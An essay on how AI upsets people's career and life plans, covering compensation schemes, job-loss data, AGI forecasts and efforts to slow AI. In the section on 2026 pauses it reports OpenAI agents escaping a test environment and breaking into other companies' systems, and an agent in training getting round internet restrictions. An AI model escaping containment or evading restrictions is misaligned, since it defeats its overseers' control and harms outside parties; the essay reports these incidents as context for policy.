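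The rulings carry some weight in China because the authorities published them as typical examples for others to follow, but neither is binding national law. The country's top court issued guidelines on AI in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes rules on cloned voices, unfair pricing and false information. Pak's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious* (2026) reported in August that employees still felt vulnerable despite the rulings, with the country's leaders pressing firms to adopt AI and the economy sluggish.

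### A job to move to, and someone to pay

Nearly all these schemes were designed for people who could move from a lost job to another that would last. Danish benefits run out after two years because most Danes find work well before then. Retraining helps only if the job it prepares people for still exists when they finish, and even the dockers' guarantee depended on growing trade. None of these schemes would help much if AI kept disrupting the jobs that people moved to.

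The schemes also need someone who can estimate how much they will pay out. Suppose an insurance fund has a million members and pays £20,000 to anyone who loses a job. If 2% of them lose their jobs in a year, the fund pays out £400 million, or about £408 for each member still in work. If 20% do, it pays out £4 billion, or £5,000 for each member still in work. A fund can prepare for a year with 20% job losses if it can predict one. Otherwise, it will probably cut benefits just when the most people need them.

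A universal income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, would remove the need to prove that AI caused a particular loss. It would also let people plan for a home and a family without having to find another job quickly, if it was large enough and they trusted it to last.

There is some evidence that promising support for longer changes what people do with it. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in some villages a small monthly payment for twelve years, and adults in others the same payment for two. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared the groups after about two years, when both had received the same amount. People who expected another ten years of payments had expanded their businesses more. This difference can only have come from what people expected, though the villagers were much poorer than most people whose jobs AI threatens.

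Money alone doesn't seem to lead many people into new careers. In an American experiment, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in 2024 that the recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group and did not move into better jobs. Recipients overall showed no clear increase in training, though younger people may have studied more. Three years of payments is too short for someone considering a seven-year course, so a permanent income might have more effect.

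Even a permanent income would not save every plan. It could support an architect through years of learning to design buildings well, but it could not provide clients who needed a person to design them. An 18-year-old still wouldn't know which skills would be worth having at 40, and a profession's standards would still be lost if nobody practised it. Few universal incomes would match a professional salary, either. An architect who had been earning £45,000 would still have to sell the house if that salary were replaced by £12,000 a year. Paying even that much to each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would cost £660 billion, about half of what the government now spends on everything, before any savings on existing benefits.

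If most wages fell, the money for compensation would have to come from whoever owned the AI systems. Many of those owners are American companies, which other governments may find hard to tax. A British family could then plan its life around a payment that depended on foreign firms' profits and each new parliament's decisions.

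## How far AI has upset people's plans so far

Any scheme to help people whose plans AI upsets needs an estimate of how many there are. By December 2026 relatively few people had lost their jobs to AI, but many others had rethought careers they had not yet begun because of it. Actual and expected effects need different evidence, but either can end a plan. A student who gives up architecture because she expects AI to take over the work has lost that career even if her forecast is wrong.

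### Jobs lost and jobs never offered

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. However, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

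Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026), so companies have blamed AI for roughly one layoff in 300. The monthly figure varies widely. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

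The Goldman figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. In June the bank's model estimated AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries it affects most. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if it had followed its normal trend. But that work ends when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers are likely to get it.

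Workers themselves report much larger losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. In the whole workforce, 3% would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Some workers may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and some employers may not have admitted that AI was the cause. The estimate is also rough because only about 38 people in the sample reported losing a job to AI. About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

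Payroll records are better evidence, because they show whom employers pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can do little. Their August 2026 revision covers millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with young people's employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

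The 19% gap compares employment in the two groups and isn't the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If each group started with 100 jobs and the less exposed group now has 110, the exposed group has about 89. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The gap appears mainly where people use AI to replace human work, while employment is steady or rising where they use it to assist workers.

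Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call these results early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and control for rising interest rates, two of the most popular rival explanations.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in the government's monthly household survey and did not find it. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds with bachelor's degrees, using data from June, July and August, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment in this group did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.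 Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

Both results could be right. A computing graduate who wanted to write software but now manages a shop counts as employed in the household survey, but is missing from software firms' payrolls. Fairlie and Wu exclude people who are still studying, so their sample omits a graduate who starts a master's degree to wait for a better job market. The payroll gap comes closer than the unemployment rate to measuring whether people have the work they trained for. That makes it the more worrying figure for people's long-term plans, though it is also less certain.

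Older workers rarely lose their jobs to AI, but they suffer more when they do. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. American factory workers who faced competition from Chinese imports had the same trouble on a much larger scale.

### Students who change course

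Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports a poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, in which 14% of American college students had thought "a great deal" about changing their subject because of AI and another 33% "a fair amount". In May, CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that four in ten students had considered a change and a quarter of workers had considered moving to another industry.

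These answers are about considering a change, which is easier than making one. A smaller group, 16% of college students, say AI has already made them change their programme, according to GZERO Media's (2026) report on the Gallup and Lumina polling. That figure depends on students' own account of their reasons. The US National Center for Education Statistics found in 2017, long before ChatGPT, that about three in ten undergraduates changed subject within three years, so some of the 16% would probably have switched anyway.

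*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has also found a shift in enrolment records. These records show what students do but not why. A student may leave computer science because of AI, because technology firms are hiring less for other reasons, or because the course is hard.

Students who change subjects because of AI have to guess again about what it will do. Fortune (2026) describes Timperman, a 20-year-old who switched her main subject to marketing in the spring of 2026 and kept analytics as a secondary one. She wanted to learn to think critically and form relationships, which she believed AI could not replace. By December, Goldman listed marketing among the fields in which AI was reducing employment. She may still have chosen well, since a marketing degree can lead to many jobs. Other students told Fortune that looking for an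 "AI-proof" subject felt like shooting at a moving target.

Little is known about whether AI has changed how much people save or how many children they have. Futurism reported on an AI safety researcher who stopped saving for retirement, but he expects AI to kill everyone, which is a different worry from an unpredictable career. Saving and birth rates also depend on house prices, wages and many other factors, so a modest effect of AI would be hard to detect.

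### 2027 or 2047

People who want to plan around AI can consult forecasts, but these differ by decades. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow it down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to do all white-collar work.

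AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a much later date. Their median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. That was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before.

The table shows what these dates would mean for the would-be architect, who hopes to start training in autumn 2027 and qualify in 2034.

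| Forecast | What AI could do | When | Stage of the applicant's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Replace the best AI researchers | Probably in 2027 | Before the course or in its first term |
| AI Futures Project | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | By the end of the first term |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 13 years after qualifying |

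If the surveyed researchers are right, the applicant would have time to repay the cost of training and become good at the job, but AI would still overtake human architects when the applicant was about 40, with more than half a career left. An architect would not get forty undisturbed years under any of these forecasts, though they differ on whether the training would be worthwhile at all.

The AI Futures Project's dates would not help the applicant choose a different degree, either. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, law and accountancy would be no safer than architecture. The applicant would have a reason to avoid long training for any office job, but would still have to guess how long manual trades would last.

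Different definitions explain only a little of the disagreement. AI that was better than top experts at virtually everything would also meet most of the survey's test, yet the dates are about twenty years apart. The survey's age probably explains more, because AI has improved a lot since 2023. But Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work together and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

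Forecasters' past accuracy is also a reason to doubt the later date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

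Their forecasts also change quickly. Between January and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August he was the most bullish of the group and gave even odds that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In the group's August models, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4%. The whole group now expects AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027.

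Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but an applicant who chose a course in September based on the August forecast would have had to reconsider before the January deadline.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stay flexible by preparing for a range of futures instead of arguing about exact dates. That is sensible for a government, but for an 18-year-old, staying flexible mostly means avoiding commitments that take years to bring benefits, such as a profession or a mortgage. This protects people from broken plans by having them make fewer long-term ones, and Belic would count that as a loss in itself.

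### What the people building AI expect

People who build AI expect far more change from it by 2030 than most of the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and Anthropic staff largely the same questions. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

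The staff and the public seem to agree about what would happen if AI did more of people's work. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The groups differ mainly over how capable AI will become and how much time it saves. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less.

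Anthropic's staff may be generalising from their own jobs. Many of them write software, which AI does particularly well, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to work there. Still, Todd's scoring supports people inside the companies more than the public. If the staff are right, most Americans are choosing careers based on false assumptions.

Roughly six in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast, but hardly any workers expect it to take over most of their own job within four years. Workers have heard that AI will change the world but have not concluded that it will change their own work, so even if everyone has been warned, the warnings have not given them notice they can act on.

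### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people will have time to adjust to AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that after something is invented, developers still have to turn it into useful products and firms have to reorganise around those products, which they can do only as fast as people and institutions change. Electric motors, for example, took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

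Narayanan thinks AI will be useful and will change jobs. He compares a job to a sandwich, where the filling is the task AI can do and the bread is the checking and supervision around it. He expects the filling to shrink and the bread to grow. An architect might draw much less and spend more time checking AI's drawings and taking responsibility for them.

Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between machines becoming able to do work and people using them for it. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines that outperform humans at every task. That difference is hard to take literally, since wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years.

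The American labour market of 2026 mostly fits this view. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, 25% of workplaces use AI, and in September employers laid off only 1% of their workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That could still happen by 2030, but unemployment is no higher than when he made the prediction. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman had also expected AI to displace more workers by now. So the leaders of AI companies have predicted AI's capabilities better than its effects on jobs, which people need to know about to plan their careers.

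Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the use of AI, so its rapid gains in mathematics and software don't refute them. Other evidence fits their view less well. American firms have adopted AI faster than they predicted six months earlier, and the employment gap for young workers has widened steadily since August 2025. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an October memo in which Goldman saw the effects spreading from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. AI can also help with its own adoption by rewriting the software a firm needs in order to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it.

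A calm year may also be a poor guide to the next few. Routine office and factory jobs disappeared in steps during the American recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and they did not come back. Goldman's economists expect job losses from AI to follow the same pattern. They think the current period of little hiring and few layoffs will last about another year, and that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. A loss of that size would be an ordinary adjustment if it were spread over thirty years, but if much of it came in one recession, people would be looking for new work when jobs were scarce.

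Even a slow adjustment would upset some people's plans. Employers who hire fewer young people are shrinking occupations much as farming shrank. But most farmers' children could choose an occupation before they had trained for one, while a 22-year-old with a computing degree has already spent years preparing for a kind of job that employers now offer less often. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, people applying for training today can expect most professions to outlast their training, but those who have just finished may still find fewer openings than they had good reason to expect.

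### The day GPT-4o disappeared

Even a small change can disrupt people's routines when it comes without notice. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year. Some users had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others had come to treat it as a friend. Many complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

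Hardly anyone lost a livelihood, and many users were happy with GPT-5. Most of the harm came from the lack of warning. With three months' notice, a writer could have finished a book with the old model and tried the new one on something less important. People who were attached to GPT-4o would still have missed it, but they could have prepared for its removal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given how many people use ChatGPT, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users had more reason to complain about this removal than about the first one, in August 2025, even though it came with more warning. Before the first removal they had only assumed that the model would stay, but the head of the company had since promised them plenty of notice, and few people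 would consider fifteen days plenty.

OpenAI could easily have given longer notice, because it alone decided when to switch the model off. No company decides when a profession's skills will stop being useful, so none can give architects a date.

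## Whether anyone can set the pace of AI

The arguments for gradual change, for letting the public decide, and for people's claim to a predictable future all depend on someone being able to slow AI down. If nobody can, people may still have a complaint about disruption, but governments could do little except compensate them.

Slowing AI can mean slowing research, which would delay new abilities; slowing release, which would keep finished models from the public for longer; or slowing adoption, which would delay the changes that firms, schools and governments make in response. Most people who say AI can't be slowed are thinking of research, where competition is fiercest.

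### The argument from competition

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

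The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to AI labs. Suppose two labs can each race or go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets a result worth 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each lab does better by racing, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Countries may face the same choice, and American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

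Even if these numbers are right, they show only that neither lab will slow down alone. Two labs that could check on each other and punish cheating would both do better by agreeing to go slowly, and the employees are asking for tools that would make such an agreement possible.

The numbers may also be wrong. If a reckless lab could lose its customers after an accident, racing alone might be worth only 2.5. Each lab would then prefer to go slowly as long as the other did. Both might still race out of distrust, but neither would if each believed the other's promise to go slowly.

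Companies also compete for staff, which can push them to slow down. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, argues that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August.

Competition puts less pressure on the adoption of AI than on its development. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Inventing something and adopting it are therefore separate choices. An architect in Leeds competes mainly with other British firms, and a British rule on the use of AI would bind all of them. An animation studio in Leeds would be harder to protect, because its clients could easily hire a foreign one.

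Research could become harder to slow if AI began to drive its own progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists and AI researchers, estimates what this would take, using an index of AI ability. By its estimate, making AI algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 6.5 points would have to raise research productivity by about the same factor, or roughly 15% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that had improved by 16 points, which is about 9% a point and so below that threshold.

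Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. They published in September, before METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the gap may have narrowed. If progress still depends on more chips and electricity, governments can limit it, and people who live near data centres can too, to some extent. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

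### Releasing AI a step at a time

AI developers' long-standing answer to the problem of pace is to release AI gradually. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. It argues that if the public gets each system as it improves, people can see what it does, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI added that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt even if it weren't needed to make AI safe, which is close to the gradualists' position.

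In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend.

One objection is that frequent releases are themselves disruptive. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the employees' statement that at the current pace, new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment "every couple of weeks". Carroll was worried about safety, but a teacher would also have trouble keeping up with that pace. A school that planned its exams around one model in September could be dealing with several better ones by the summer.

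Suppose AI improves by 12 units a year. A company could release one unit a month or all 12 each August. Monthly releases make each step smaller, which helps people notice problems early. Yearly releases would give schools a fixed date to prepare for, then eleven months without another release. Both schedules bring 84 units of change during a seven-year training course. Gradual release doesn't reduce the pace unless the company also holds back some of what it has built.

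OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recommends that AI about as capable as that year's systems "should diffuse everywhere", with little extra regulation. It also predicts that daily life will feel surprisingly constant because people's habits change slowly. If so, slow adoption, rather than the timing of releases, protects people's plans.

Companies sometimes release a model to selected partners first. If the model is good at hacking, this gives security teams time to repair software before attackers can use it. Similarly, if developers published a new design model's capabilities a year before releasing it, architecture schools would at least have time to change the next year's teaching.

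### Who slowed AI in 2026, and why

Companies and governments did slow or interrupt parts of AI's development in 2026, and others proposed to.

| Action | Who acted | How long it lasted | What it affected | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, summer | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Research | Security and alignment |
| Training pause, September | OpenAI | 11 days | Research | A gap in security |
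| Withdrawal of two models | US Commerce Department | 19 days | Release | Apparently national security |
| Draft export controls | China's commerce ministry | Not yet final | Spread to other countries | Rivalry and misuse |
| Call for an agreement on human control | British prime minister | No limits yet | Nothing yet | Human control of AI |

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two other companies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. So OpenAI slowed down while its main rival carried on, which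 is not what the argument from competition would lead us to expect. But a two-year pause would be much harder for a company to accept.

The second pause began after 20 September, when an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that training run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. ChatGPT kept working as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

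*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. By mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the best models available.

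A joint pause might last longer. Sam Altman raised the idea at a staff meeting in September, but rivals may find it hard to agree, as Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. The shortage slowed adoption a little, though nobody intended it to.

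The US government has shown that it can act fast. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Export controls are a national security tool, and officials were already alarmed by AI's hacking abilities, so the aim was probably not to spare people disruption. The withdrawal itself disrupted customers who had begun to rely on the models. The analysis also describes a June executive order that asks companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this voluntary, but the analysis argues that the system amounts to licensing.

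China's proposal of 16 October would control exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that it covers running restricted models abroad but not foreign users' access to them through websites and apps, and that it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls might slow AI's spread to some countries but would not slow it inside China, where leaders are pressing firms to adopt AI.

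On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Such an agreement could limit the pace of research, but so far it is only a proposal.

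None of these governments or companies acted mainly to spare people disruption. Altman came closest when he said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". He was speaking after the July break-ins, so he was probably thinking more about defences against hacking than about careers. These cases show that a company or government can stop a particular activity within days when it sees a danger. Slowing AI for years so that people can plan their lives would be much harder, and nobody has tried it.

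### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy, have controlled their own pace of change for over a century. They accept some new technology. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the writer Kevin Kelly describes how an Amish man who wants to try a new device may ask his bishop for permission. The bishop may agree on condition that the man gives it up if it harms his family or neighbours, and the community then watches what happens.

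Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early twentieth century, until their church decided that home phones disrupted community life. The church later compromised by letting neighbours share a phone in a shed outside, where they could call a doctor but were less likely to chat for hours. It judged the telephone by its effect on how people lived together, which few governments do with AI.

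This practice would be hard to copy on a large scale. An Amish church district has a few dozen families who know one another and share a religion, so they largely agree on what a device should be for, unlike the people of a country of 70 million. The Amish can also watch what a technology does to their neighbours before they decide whether to adopt it, but if the whole world waited, there would be nobody to watch. They control only what they adopt. Other people go on inventing things, and the Amish still use modern hospitals.

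Controlling their own technology does not protect the Amish from outside markets. Land in Lancaster County has become so expensive that many Amish men now work in carpentry or other small businesses instead of farming. Similarly, a town that kept AI out of its architects' offices could lose its architects if clients hired firms elsewhere.

Larger communities could still run the same kind of trial, with the same condition, much as Stockholm did with its charge on drivers. But a trial of AI tutors would be of little use if the schools had already dismissed the teachers they would need to go back to teaching without them.

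### Raising society's capacity to absorb change

If AI can't be slowed, societies could try to get better at handling change. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the car, which became widely beneficial only after societies added traffic laws, driving licences and seat belts. But the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, 60 years after Ford began selling the Model T. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that people took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but have only years for AI.

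In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how ready a country is. They look at vulnerability, meaning conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. They distinguish coping capacity, which helps a country respond and recover right after a shock, from adaptive capacity, which helps it prepare over years. Other researchers add transformative capacity, the ability to rebuild a system in a new and better form. Gandhi and colleagues include this in adaptive capacity for now.

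They have so far suggested indicators only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, but the same ideas can apply to work. If AI suddenly replaced many architects, unemployment benefits would help the country cope. Good careers data and long retraining courses would help it adapt. Making a universal income, instead of wages, most people's main support would transform it.

These capacities can conflict, because coping usually means keeping a system as it is and transformation means replacing it. Someone who has paid into a workplace pension for thirty years could lose out if the country rebuilt its pension system around a universal income. A government that transforms institutions to cope with AI may therefore upset plans that AI itself would not have affected.

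Measuring a society's capacity to cope with AI would help governments and developers match the pace of AI to that capacity. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could set stronger safeguards in less prepared countries. But when they tried their framework for measuring this capacity on Australia, they could not tell whether the country's results were good enough, because nobody has defined an adequate level of resilience. A government would face the same problem if it promised to slow AI until the labour market was ready.

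A greater capacity to handle change may not make up for faster change. Cunningham and colleagues conjecture that transition costs plausibly rise with the speed of change. They mention the China shock, but the comparison of American towns showed that the effects of speed and size can't be separated in that case. Suppose, for example, that the harm done in a year is the square of the amount of change that year. Ten units of change in one year would do 100 units of harm, while one unit a year for ten years would do 10 in total. Doubling society's capacity might halve the harm of the fast change to 50, which is still five times the harm of the slow change.

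If harm is proportional to the amount of change, the same amount of change does the same harm at any speed. Slowing down would then only postpone the harm, and increasing people's capacity to adapt would be the better remedy.

### What kind of slowing protects a plan

Slower research would help people in every profession at once, but it would also delay cures, and firms would go on adopting the AI that already exists. People could plan around a slowdown only if they knew how long it would last. OpenAI's pauses ended when the company thought its systems were secure, and nobody outside the company could have predicted when that would be. A pause with such an unpredictable end doesn't help someone choosing a seven-year course, even if it lasts much longer than 11 days.

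Releasing AI models more slowly mainly protects short-term plans. A six-month delay could give a court time to write rules for AI-generated evidence. Slower release would matter for careers only if companies kept it up for years, and a rival could release a similar model in the meantime.

Slower adoption can protect particular plans, because a government can limit the use of AI one occupation at a time. It can use rules as well as the temporary taxes that gradualists favour, and it can announce the dates in advance. Workers can sometimes win limits too. Jedlička cites the American screenwriters' union, which went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

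Suppose the British government announced in January 2027 that a qualified architect must approve every building design until at least 2044. Someone who qualified in 2034 could count on the law requiring architects for another ten years. But they might still not find a job, because if AI let one architect approve five times as many designs, firms would need far fewer architects. Also limiting how many designs each architect could approve would protect more jobs but make buildings more expensive.

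Fast research would make such a rule harder to keep. If the computing cost of a fixed task keeps falling fourfold a year, a design that costs £10,000 to generate in 2027 would cost less than £10 in 2032. Clients would still have to pay for an architect's approval, and they would have growing reason to ask parliament to drop the rule. The applicant would therefore have to guess both what AI will be able to do by 2044 and whether several future parliaments will keep a promise made in 2027.
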